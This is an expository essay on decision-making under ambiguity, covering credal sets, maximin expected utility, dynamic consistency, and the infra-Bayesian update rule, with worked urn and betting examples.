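No value of q fits the usual choices. With any single prior, the two bets on urn II are together worth $100, as much as the two bets on urn I, so they can't both be worth less than $50. Kosoy points out that this argument doesn't depend on symmetry between the colours. With an interval, the worst case for a bet on red is an urn with few red balls, and the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with many, so both bets lose value. Each is worth only $30 alone, but the lower expectation of the pair is $100, because someone who owns both bets is certain to collect $100.

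Hill (2018) reports in *Decision under Uncertainty* that later experiments confirmed the tendency, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy some experimenters have found it rarer than most researchers assume. Researchers also dispute its cause. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the choices as a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet usually knows something. If people suspect that someone can manipulate the odds, a game-theoretic model with precise probabilities accounts for their caution. The experiments therefore show that a pattern many people find reasonable is incompatible with the simplest Bayesian model, but not that people reason with credal sets.

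### What the rule requires of preferences

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out exactly which preferences the rule allows. They set out the result in a working paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, and the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published it in 1989. An option in their framework, an "act", assigns a lottery with known odds to every state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. The axioms are:

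1. Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: if the person prefers f to g, mixing both in the same proportion with an act h that gives the same lottery in every state does not change the preference, and the converse also holds.
3. Continuity: if g ranks strictly between f and h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
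4. Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

Certainty-independence replaces the classical independence axiom, which lets h be any act. The second urn shows the reason for the restriction. Let f be the bet on red and g the bet on black. If a person is indifferent between them, classical independence implies that they remain indifferent after both are mixed equally with g, so the equal mixture of f and g is no better than g alone. But the mixture wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so with t = 0.2 it is worth $50, while g is worth $30. Mixing with g hedges against the composition of the urn, and mixing with a constant lottery can't.

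Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions, for some utility function and some such set. If the preferences also satisfy the sixth axiom, the set is unique. The theorem also gives a foundation to the minimax criterion, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for statistical problems where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

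Peter Walley arrived at the same sets from betting prices. His lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and his upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Bruno de Finetti's classical argument for precise probabilities requires the two prices to be equal. Walley drops that requirement. With t = 0.2, for example, a person might buy the bet on red in urn II for up to $30, sell it for $70 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

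The buying prices need only be coherent. The price of a gamble must be at least its smallest possible payoff, doubling a gamble must double its price, and the price of two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices. By the envelope theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of distributions. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) describes such sets as considerably more general than belief functions and possibility measures, two popular models of partial ignorance, but concedes that they may not be informative enough for some purposes.

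The philosopher Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set", distinguished beliefs that are precise but hard to introspect from beliefs that remain indeterminate however carefully a person examines them. He thought the second kind more important, and compared a person with such beliefs to a committee whose members disagree. Neither Walley nor Levi used the worst case as the basic criterion of choice, so one can accept credal sets without accepting maximin.

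### A bet against Omega

A standard argument for infra-Bayesianism uses a betting game. Omega, an extremely good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions. The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega chooses one question to ask the other player, who may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of 1/2, and computes the value of a bet as

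0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05

So he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can foresee how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His true expected payoff is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

Making Bob more suspicious never leads him to refuse the bet, as long as he uses a single probability distribution under which his bet affects neither the answers nor Omega's choice of question. Whatever probability he gives to yes after hearing the question, either yes or no is at least 50% likely, so a bet on the more likely answer seems to be worth at least five cents.

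Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also treats the four pairs of answers as equally likely, but she has no opinion about how Omega chooses which question to ask. Her credal set contains every joint distribution over the answers and the question asked in which the four pairs are equally likely. For the plan "bet yes on either question", the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. This plan, like any other that fixes a bet on both questions, therefore has a lower expectation of −0.475. Betting on only one question is slightly worse, at −0.50, because Omega can ask that question exactly when the bet would lose. Refusing to bet is worth zero under every distribution, so Ingrid refuses.

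Her refusal depends on what Omega can predict. Suppose Ingrid waits for the question and then tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no. If Omega can't foresee the toss, she is right half the time whichever question it asks. Her expected payoff is then +0.05 under every distribution in the set, so she should bet under the maximin rule. If Omega predicts the toss correctly with probability q and uses its forecast to choose the question, she loses with probability 1/4 + q/2. Her expected payoff is then 0.575 − 1.05q, which is negative once q exceeds about 0.55. The maximin rule therefore supports refusing only if Omega can predict Ingrid's coin noticeably better than chance, or if she has no private coin.

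The example is also less damaging to Bayesians than it may appear. An environment can respond to the agent's actions, so "any bet loses three times in four" describes a single, very simple environment. A Bayesian with this hypothesis in his class would soon learn to refuse to bet. The argument works against Bob because he assumes that his bet doesn't influence what he faces. Ingrid has the advantage of being safe from Omega without having to work out how it responds to her.

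### Other ways to choose with the same set

Maximin is one of several rules that use a credal set, and these rules can lead to different choices even in small problems. Suppose the chance of red is again anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agent can bet on red, bet on black, or take a fixed payment.

| | Bet on red | Bet on black | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if red | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Payoff if black | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
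| Lowest expected payoff | 3 | 1.8 | **3.5** |
| Largest regret | **1.2** | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Hurwicz score, α = 1/2 | **5** | 3 | 3.5 |
| Smooth-ambiguity value | **4.58** | 2.75 | 3.5 |

Under maximin, the agent takes the fixed payment if it can't randomise. If it can, its best choice is to bet on red with probability 3/8 and on black with probability 5/8, which yields 3.75 on average whatever the urn contains.

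Minimax regret is a decision rule that goes back to Leonard Savage. (Maximin regret is a measure of learning rather than a decision rule.) In the version used here, the agent calculates how far each option falls short of the best one under each distribution in the set, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. It bets on red, because taking the fixed payment could forgo 3.5 points if red is likely. A weakness of the rule is that adding an option the agent would not take can change its choice between the others. If the agent could also take a gamble that loses 23.5 on red and pays 21.5 on black, the largest regrets would become 5 for the bet on red and 4.5 for the fixed payment. The agent would then take the fixed payment, even though the payoffs of both original options are unchanged.

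Leonid Hurwicz's criterion scores an option by α times its lowest expected payoff plus 1 − α times its highest. Unlike maximin, it can account for Hill's report that people who avoid the unknown urn when there are two colours tend to choose it when there are ten. If any composition is possible, α = 0.7 gives a bet on the unknown urn a value of 0.3 in both cases, which is below the known urn's 0.5 with two colours but above its 0.1 with ten. Under maximin, if the ten colours are equally attractive, each has a lower probability of at most 0.1, so a bet on the unknown urn is never worth more than a bet on the known one.

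Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Here it permits both bets but forbids the fixed payment, which maximin chooses, because whatever the chance of red, one of the bets is worth at least 3.75, more than the payment. What the rule permits can also depend on whether the set is convex. If the fixed payment were 4, it would be the best option only when the chance of red is between 1/3 and 0.4, so the rule would forbid it for a set containing only 0.3 and 0.7 but permit it for the full interval.

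The smooth ambiguity rule of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji puts a second-order probability μ on the distributions and ranks options by the average of φ(E_P[r]) under μ. The function φ is concave, so it penalises variation in the expected payoff. The table uses the logarithm for φ, gives the chances 0.3 and 0.7 equal weight, and converts the result back into points. The resulting agent is cautious but still bets on red.

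Maximin has an advantage over these rivals for an agent that has to learn in an environment it can't model. Its score of 3.5 is a lower bound on the chosen bet's value under every distribution in the set, whereas the bet on red has a Hurwicz score of 5 but might be worth only 3. Smooth ambiguity needs the second-order distribution μ, and the agent may have no better grounds for choosing one than it had for choosing a prior.

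### Does the worst case paralyse the agent?

The worst-case rule can't guide an agent's choice if the same disaster is the worst case for every action. Suppose the agent with the two buttons can't rule out that a meteor will come through the ceiling and kill it. If the credal set puts no upper limit on the meteor's probability, both buttons have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

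Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent can combine Knightian uncertainty with ordinary probability. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including the meteor. An action's score is the weighted sum of its lower expectations under the two hypotheses. If left is worth 0.5 and right 0.8 when the machines work normally, and both are worth zero in the worst case of the other hypothesis, the scores are 0.475 and 0.76, so the agent presses right. The second hypothesis doesn't affect the choice because it reduces every score in the same way. A hypothesis on which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does wouldn't affect the choice either.

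The reply fails when some action is still worth something in the disaster. Suppose the agent can also phone its family, which is worth 0.1 on a normal day and 0.4 if a meteor is due this evening. Pressing buttons is worth nothing if the meteor is due. At a weight of 0.05 for the meteor, phoning scores 0.115 and the agent still presses right. But if the agent has no idea how likely the meteor is, the worst case is 0.1 for phoning and 0 for pressing right, so it phones every day. With these numbers, the agent stops pressing buttons once its credal set includes a meteor probability above 7/8. The defence against paralysis therefore needs an upper bound on the probability of disaster, but a credal set is supposed to be useful precisely when the agent finds it hard to supply such numbers.

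Looking at choices one at a time can also make an agent too cautious. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. An agent that can't rule out any bias will refuse each bet on its own because it might lose $10, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. A maximin agent that knows both offers are coming, and compares whole policies, accepts both. Elga originally argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but later acknowledged in an erratum that some rules can.

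### Belief, taste and the width of the set

The second urn raises a similar problem. If any mixture of colours is possible, a bet on black has a lower expectation of zero, so a maximin agent with this credal set would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill discusses the natural reply that beliefs may go beyond the information given. A person whose probabilities for black run from 0.4 to 0.6 values the bet on the unknown urn at 0.4 and so prefers it to the bet on the known urn.

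Her set may run from 0.4 to 0.6 because she believes that extreme mixtures are unlikely, or because she is willing to live with more uncertainty, and we can't tell which from her choices. Economists call one person more uncertainty averse than another if, whenever the first finds an uncertain act at least as good as a sure amount, the second does too. For two maximin agents with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the more averse agent's set contains the other's. We therefore can't distinguish a difference in taste from a difference in belief by looking at their choices. Hill points out that this would undermine the common practice in public decisions of having experts, such as climate scientists, supply the facts and society supply the values.

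The smooth ambiguity model separates belief, represented by μ, from attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ. Hill objects that a taste parameter then has to represent how much evidence there is. He prefers a family of nested credal sets, in which larger sets represent judgements the agent holds with more confidence. A separate rule selects a larger set when the stakes are higher.

The maximin rule also produces a different kind of caution from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose an agent may stake any amount x, up to some limit, at even odds that the next odd-numbered bit is 1. Let p be the lowest probability of a 1 in its credal set. The lower expectation of the bet is x(2p − 1), so the agent stakes everything it can if p is above 1/2 and nothing if p is below. A risk-averse person who suspects that 1 is slightly more likely would make a small bet. Infra-Bayesians can also insist that the set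 is a factual claim that the true distribution lies inside it. The guarantee depends on that claim, not on anyone's tastes. This answers Hill's worry only if something other than the agent's choices determines the set.

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever calls for imprecise beliefs. James Joyce compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with one that nobody has tossed. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, whereas a credal set can be {1/2} for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of precision reply that the Bayesian's beliefs about the two coins differ in how they respond to new evidence. Under Laplace's rule, one more head moves the forecast from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the first coin, but to 0.667 for the second. This difference in belief is real, but it gives no reason to prefer a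 bet on the first coin today.

Mark Kaplan maintains that even an ideal reasoner should not have precise probabilities when the evidence is thin. Miriam Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that only limited computing capacity excuses real people from having one. The infra-Bayesian argument is compatible with Schoenfield's position because it concerns agents with limited computing capacity.

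However, the argument from complexity does not determine how imprecise an agent's beliefs should be, because it applies to almost every environment, including many in which a single model works well enough. Comparing the decisions that different beliefs lead to does not resolve this if the decisions are scored by expected reward under a precise prior, because using such a prior already assumes that beliefs should be precise.

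An agent that faces the same problem repeatedly does not have to choose the width of its credal set in advance, because it can treat several credal sets as rival hypotheses. For example, under one hypothesis the odd bits are 1 at least 60% of the time, and under another they are unconstrained. The agent can occasionally bet that an odd bit will be 1, and stop if it keeps losing. If the first hypothesis is true, each dollar it stakes at even odds earns at least 20 cents on average. If the odd bits are instead chosen to make it lose, it loses only the few bets it needed to find that out.

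## Updating a set of distributions without contradicting earlier plans

An agent that treats several credal sets as rival hypotheses needs a way to revise them when it observes something. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in each set, can make an agent that uses the maximin rule drop its plan as soon as the situation it planned for arises.

### The three-colour urn

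The urn described earlier holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown numbers. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and earns a point for being right. If it is, the agent receives a fixed prize without betting. The prize is one point in one version of the game and zero in the other.

Let y be the probability of yellow, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and black has 2/3 − y. Suppose the agent gets a point if the ball is yellow. A plan to bet on red succeeds if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1/3 + y and might be as low as 1/3. A plan to bet on black succeeds if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever y is. So the maximin agent plans to bet on black. If the agent gets nothing for yellow, the plan to bet on red succeeds with probability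 1/3 and the plan to bet on black might have no chance of success, so the agent plans to bet on red.

The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow, and conditions every distribution on this. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1 − y), which ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has 60. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red therefore has a lower expectation of 1/3 and a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent bets on red in both versions. When yellow pays a point, this reverses the agent's plan and cuts the value it can guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. An agent that can toss a coin after hearing the news does no better at keeping to its plans. It would choose between red and black at random, which guarantees 1/2 instead of 2/3 when yellow pays a point, and 1/6 instead of 1/3 when it doesn't.

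An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still prefers the plan it preferred beforehand. The agent with the urn is not dynamically consistent, even though it foresaw the observation and knew how it would respond.

The reversal also occurs when ignorance is less extreme. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) analyse an urn with the same proportions but a narrower set of distributions. In the colours used here, the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12, and after conditioning, the probability of red lies between 4/9 and 4/7. The bet on red is then worth 4/9 and the bet on black 3/7, so the agent again switches to red when yellow pays a point.

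They also give a general reason why a cleverer formula can't solve the problem. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two versions of the game offer identical bets on the same ball. In economics, consequentialism is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A consequentialist agent has to make the same bet in both versions, but its best plans for the two versions differ, so it must break one of them. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, ran a variation of this experiment in which people chose before and after a signal. Most of those who were indifferent to ambiguity satisfied both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, the principle of sticking to one's earlier plan. This is as expected, since the two never conflict for someone who maximises expected reward under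 a single distribution.

### When any news makes the agent less certain

Conditioning every distribution can also widen the range of probabilities the agent gives an event, whatever it observes, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose the agent knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of a second. Someone tosses both independently and reports only whether they show the same face. Let p be the second coin's chance of heads. If the faces match, the probability that the fair coin shows heads is p. If they differ, it is 1 − p. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the agent's probability that the fair coin shows heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

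Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied dilation in 1993, and Hill treats the arguments based on it as related to those about dynamic choice. For example, an agent might hold a ticket that pays one point if the fair coin lands heads. Before the report, it would not sell the ticket for less than half a point. Afterwards, the ticket's lower expectation is zero, so the agent would sell it for a hundredth of a point, and it could have predicted this without knowing what the report would be.

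### Rectangular sets

The classical solution in economics still conditions every distribution in the set, but restricts which sets an agent may use. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) break each distribution into stages. The next stage gives the probabilities of what the agent is about to learn, and later stages give the probabilities of what follows each thing it might learn. They require the set to be rectangular, which means that it contains every distribution that combines the next stage of one member with the later stages of others.

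Their theorem concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every moment and depend only on what can still happen. Under some further standard assumptions about risk and time, such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditions every member separately. It can then find its best plan by working backwards from the end:

Vₜ = min { E_m[ uₜ + β Vₜ₊₁ ] : m ∈ Mₜ }

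Here uₜ is the reward at time t, β is a discount factor, and Mₜ is the set of distributions over the next observation. Any choice of the sets Mₜ yields exactly one rectangular set.

The urn's set is not rectangular, because the number of yellow balls determines both the probability of drawing "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow". These probabilities are 1 and 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, and 1/3 and 1 if there are 60. The smallest rectangular set containing the original lets them vary independently between 1/3 and 1. Red's overall probability then ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent has been told that exactly a third of the balls are red.

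With the enlarged set, the agent is consistent only because it now plans to bet on red in both versions. When yellow pays a point, the plan to bet on black had an expected payoff of exactly 2/3 under the original set, but its lower expectation is now zero because the enlarged set includes an urn full of red balls. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a similar urn and concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

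They defend the enlargement by separating the laws that a person considers possible from the set that represents her preferences. The second set also reflects her reasoning by backward induction, so it need not match what she knows about the urn. This is a fair answer for an economist modelling behaviour, but less satisfactory for an agent that wants guarantees. The larger set still contains the true law, so its lower expectations remain valid bounds, but the best guarantee in the urn example falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

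Rectangular sets suit processes whose probabilities can vary freely within their allowed ranges at each step, as robust Markov decision processes usually assume. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a random walk that moves up or down by one, where the chance of moving up can be anywhere in an interval at every step. Rectangular sets cannot represent constraints that link the probabilities at different steps. Suppose a coin has a fixed probability of heads, p, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can bet that the next two flips will differ. The chance of winning is 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. In the corresponding rectangular set, p can change after the first flip to favour the face that came up, so the lowest chance of winning drops to 0.4.

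Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set of distributions for the urn would already be rectangular. This dependence is awkward for an agent that chooses what to observe next, because its choices affect that order.

### Conditioning only some of the distributions

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and give up consequentialism. They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selecting them so that the plan chosen in advance remains optimal. In their version of the urn, red's probability after the news lies between 4/9 and 4/7. The agent keeps only values of 1/2 or more if yellow pays nothing, and only values of 1/2 or less if yellow pays a point.

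Hanany and Klibanoff show that the updated set must depend on the decision problem by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 of a point whether the ball is red or black. Without this option, the value 1/2 alone would work for both versions of the game. Adding it leaves the best plans unchanged, but to stick to them the agent must now keep only values of at least 19/36 in one version and at most 17/36 in the other, and no value satisfies both.

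They trace this to a point by the economist Mark Machina. If a person's preferences about what happens on one branch depend on what would have happened on another, she can't stay consistent by looking only at the branch she is on. Maximin preferences have this feature because the worst case for a plan depends on all its branches together.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism also gives up consequentialism, but it does so by keeping information that conditioning discards. For each distribution, the agent records how probable the distribution made the observation and how much reward the agent could expect, under that distribution, from the branches that the observation has ruled out. With both, the agent can still work out the worst case for its whole plan.

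The record is an a-measure, a pair (λμ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. If f is any quantity between 0 and 1, the a-measure assigns it the value

λE_μ[f] + b

A set of a-measures assigns f the lowest value that any member gives it. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every member has λ = 1 and b = 0.

To state the update, let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and let g be the return that the agent's plan earns on each complete history. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in this form:

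1. Replace each (λμ, b) by (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]). The first part keeps only the probability that lies on the observed branch, without scaling it back up to one. The offset grows by the return expected from the branches that are gone.
2. Let v₀ and v₁ be the values that the resulting set assigns to the constants 0 and 1. Subtract v₀ from every offset, then divide both parts of every pair by v₁ − v₀. The constants 0 and 1 now have the values 0 and 1 again.

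The proof of dynamic consistency takes only a few lines. After the first step, the value of f is the minimum, over the original set, of

λE_μ[Lf + (1 − L)g] + b

This is the value that the agent gave, before the observation, to the plan that returns f if L happens and g if it doesn't. The second step subtracts the same constant from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the order of the values. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it ranked the plans that contained them.

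Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent of this rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism, as a way of ordering acts. A-measures put the rule in a form that a learning agent can store and carry forward. Updating on one observation and then on another, with the same g, gives the same result as updating on both at once, so the agent need not revisit the whole tree of possible histories at each update.

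### The urn again

For each possible y, the agent starts with a pair consisting of an offset of zero and a distribution that gives probability 1/3 to red, 2/3 − y to black and y to yellow.

If yellow pays a point, hearing "not yellow" leaves 1/3 on red and 2/3 − y on black, and raises the offset to y. No rescaling is necessary, because the constant 0 still has value 0 (y may be zero) and the constant 1 still has value 1 (the three numbers add up to 1). A bet on red is worth 1/3 + y, which may be as low as 1/3, and a bet on black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3.

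If yellow pays nothing, the offset stays at zero. The lowest value of the constant 1 is now 1/3, at y = 2/3, so the agent multiplies everything by three. Each pair then puts weight 1 on red and 2 − 3y on black. A bet on red is worth 1, and a bet on black may be worth nothing.

| Lower expectation | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to bet on red | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Plan to bet on black | **2/3** | 0 |
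| Red, after conditioning every distribution | **1/3** | **1/3** |
| Black, after conditioning every distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Red, after the infra-Bayesian update | 1/3 | **1** |
| Black, after the infra-Bayesian update | **2/3** | 0 |

The choice after the infra-Bayesian update matches the plan in both versions. Renormalising rescales the values, so only comparisons on the same scale matter, and the value of 1 for red in the last column does not mean that the agent is certain to win.

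The prize for yellow was fixed, but in general g depends on what the agent would have done on the other branches. Diffractor illustrates this with a fair coin that the agent sees before it names a face. There are two possible environments, and the agent assigns them no probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 if it names the face that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whichever face it names, but after heads it earns 1 for naming tails and 0 for naming heads.

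Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent's best answer now depends on what it would have said after tails. In the heads branch alone, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, which is the best answer there, the tails branch contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now gives totals of 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent should say "tails". If it would have said "heads" after tails, the tails branch would contribute 0 and 0.25. The worst cases would then be 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent should say "heads".

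The same method also works for the ticket on the fair coin. If a buyer offers the same price regardless of the report, the agent's best plan is to sell the ticket when the price is above half a point and keep it when the price is below. The infra-Bayesian agent follows this plan after either report, so it no longer sells the ticket for a penny.

### Minimal points

Many pairs in an updated set are redundant, because another pair gives every quantity between 0 and 1 a value at least as low. The remaining pairs are called minimal points, and they determine every lower expectation.

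In the urn example, each version leaves a single minimal point. If yellow has a payoff of 1, that point is the pair with y = 0. The other pairs are redundant because raising y moves weight from black to the offset, which can't lower any value when the payoff on black is at most 1. The result is the ordinary distribution with 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black. If yellow has a payoff of 0, the minimal point is the pair with y = 2/3, which makes red certain. The agent acts as though the urn had no yellow balls in the first version and 60 in the second.

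Maximum likelihood updating, an older rule, conditions only the distributions that made the observation most probable. It also selects the urn with no yellow balls, but it does so in both versions, so it gives the wrong bet when yellow pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that every standard rule for updating maximin preferences fails in at least one of the two versions.

A prize of half a point for yellow shows why the offsets can't be dispensed with. Two corners of the set then survive:

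- 1/2 on red and 1 on black, with an offset of 0 (from y = 0)
- 1/2 on red and 0 on black, with an offset of 1/2 (from y = 2/3)

Mixtures of the two corners are also minimal, but a mixture is never worse than both corners. No set of ordinary distributions gives the same values. At this prize on yellow, the two bets are each worth 1/2. The agent bets on black if the prize is larger and on red if it is smaller.

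Aryal and colleagues' software relies on these corners. The first step of the update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. A program that starts with finitely many corners can therefore update only the corners.

For theorems, it is more convenient to include all the redundant points instead. An infradistribution is a closed convex set that contains every pair one could add without lowering any value. This includes pairs with some negative weight, provided the offset is large enough to keep all their values at or above zero. The minimal points must still be a-measures, values must vary continuously with f, and the constants 0 and 1 must have values 0 and 1. Each belief then has exactly one representation, because any two different infradistributions assign different values to some f.

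### Concave functionals, and Bayes' rule as a special case

One can also forget the set and keep only the values. Let h(f) be the lower expectation that an infradistribution assigns to f. With a prize of half a point for yellow, for instance, the updated belief about the urn is

h(f) = f(red)/2 + min( f(black), 1/2 )

Every such h is monotone, normalised, uniformly continuous and concave. Monotone means that a quantity that is larger everywhere never has a lower value, and normalised means that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Concave means that a mixture of f and f′ is worth at least the same mixture of their values, which expresses the benefit of hedging. Conversely, every h with these four properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. This correspondence is a case of Legendre–Fenchel duality, which converts a concave function into the set of planes that lie above its graph and back again.

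In this form the whole update fits on one line:

h′(f) = [ h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ] / [ h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ]

When h represents a single probability distribution μ, it is linear, so the contributions of the two branches add. The terms in g then cancel in both the numerator and the denominator, leaving Bayes' rule, E_μ[Lf] / E_μ[L]. A Bayesian therefore doesn't need to remember the value of the other branches, because it adds the same constant to every option. With a set of distributions, that value can affect which distribution is the worst case.

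Bayes' rule also appears when the agent has a prior over several infradistributions. The agent updates each one and multiplies its prior weight by the denominator of the formula, which serves as a likelihood. If the hypotheses are all ordinary distributions, this is ordinary Bayesian learning.

The update is undefined when its denominator is zero. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the urn, not even that some balls are red, and wins nothing if the ball drawn is yellow. In the worst case every ball is yellow, so nothing the agent plans for "not yellow" can raise the guaranteed value. Updating on "not yellow" is then undefined, just as conditioning on an event of probability zero is. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this case by considering only events to which every distribution in the set gives a positive probability. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis for which the denominator is zero gets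 a weight of zero, and the agent decides using the other hypotheses.

### Beliefs that depend on prizes the agent can no longer win

A drawback of dynamic consistency is that an agent's choices can depend on rewards it can no longer receive. Suppose two agents have the same initial beliefs about the urn, but one holds a ticket worth one point if the ball is yellow. Both then learn that the ball is not yellow. The ticket is now worthless, but the agent holding it bets on black and the other bets on red.

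The ticket can also change whether the same news counts for or against a hypothesis. Suppose each agent initially gave equal weight to the hypothesis about this urn and to a rival hypothesis on which "not yellow" has a probability of exactly 1/2. For the agent with the ticket, the factors that replace the likelihoods are 1 and 1/2, so its weight on the first hypothesis rises to 2/3. For the other agent, the factors are 1/3 and 1/2, so its weight on the first hypothesis falls to 2/5.

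Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such behaviour a reason to reject the whole approach. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs or aversion to information, which most economists would call absurd. They add that "beliefs" in this literature have little to do with what economists usually mean by the word.

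Both criticisms apply in the urn example, but to different agents. The infra-Bayesian agent's bet depends on the losing ticket, which is a sunk cost. An agent that conditions every distribution ignores the ticket. But if yellow earns a point and this agent can foresee its own change of mind, it would give up as much as a third of a point to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Without that information, it would bet on black and be guaranteed an expected 2/3 of a point, but learning the answer will make it switch to red, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 1/3.

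In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these implications, including the refusal of free information, reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. That reasonably describes the conditioning agent, which can't commit to its plan and so has to weigh the benefit of new information against the trouble it will cause. An infra-Bayesian agent has no such reason to avoid information, since it can always follow the plan it would have followed without it.

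The best defence of sticking to the plan is that the ticket was relevant to it. Together, the ticket and the bet on black covered all 60 balls of unknown colour, so their combined expected value didn't depend on the mixture. The agent bets on black because this hedge was part of the best policy it could adopt in advance. Over 300 rounds, each with a ticket and a fresh urn that may have any mixture, an agent that sticks to the plan expects 200 points whatever the urns contain. An agent that switches to red after "not yellow" expects 100 points if none of the urns has any yellow balls.

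Its expected value is 300, however, if every urn has 60. The plan has the better worst case but is not better in every case, so the defence will persuade only those who already accept maximin for whole policies. The defence also justifies the action better than it justifies calling the updated infradistribution a "belief". Both agents have learned the same things about the ball, and an onlooker who wanted to know the chance of black would have to remove the ticket's influence from either agent's updated infradistribution before using it. The earlier worry that a credal set mixes belief with taste is stronger here, because the update itself takes the agent's rewards as an input.

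Some economists have tried to avoid choosing between the two principles. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a way of revising beliefs under ambiguity that is consequentialist, works by backward induction and leaves preferences unchanged over time. Their agents may instead care about when uncertainty is resolved, even if they cannot use the information. Hill (2020) argues that the standard formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict.

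A learning agent has a more practical reason to use the infra-Bayesian rule. A regret bound applies to a whole policy, which the agent chooses before observing anything. If the agent departs from that policy partway through, the bound no longer applies to its behavior.

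## Environments that contain a predictor of the agent's policy

Other people and machines can also find out about an agent's policy and react to it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its maker runs a trial in which the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which days are which, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the results may well favour careful driving. If the maker then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can safely cut in front of these cars. Journeys will then take much longer than on the careful days of the trial, although the cars drive exactly as they did on those days.

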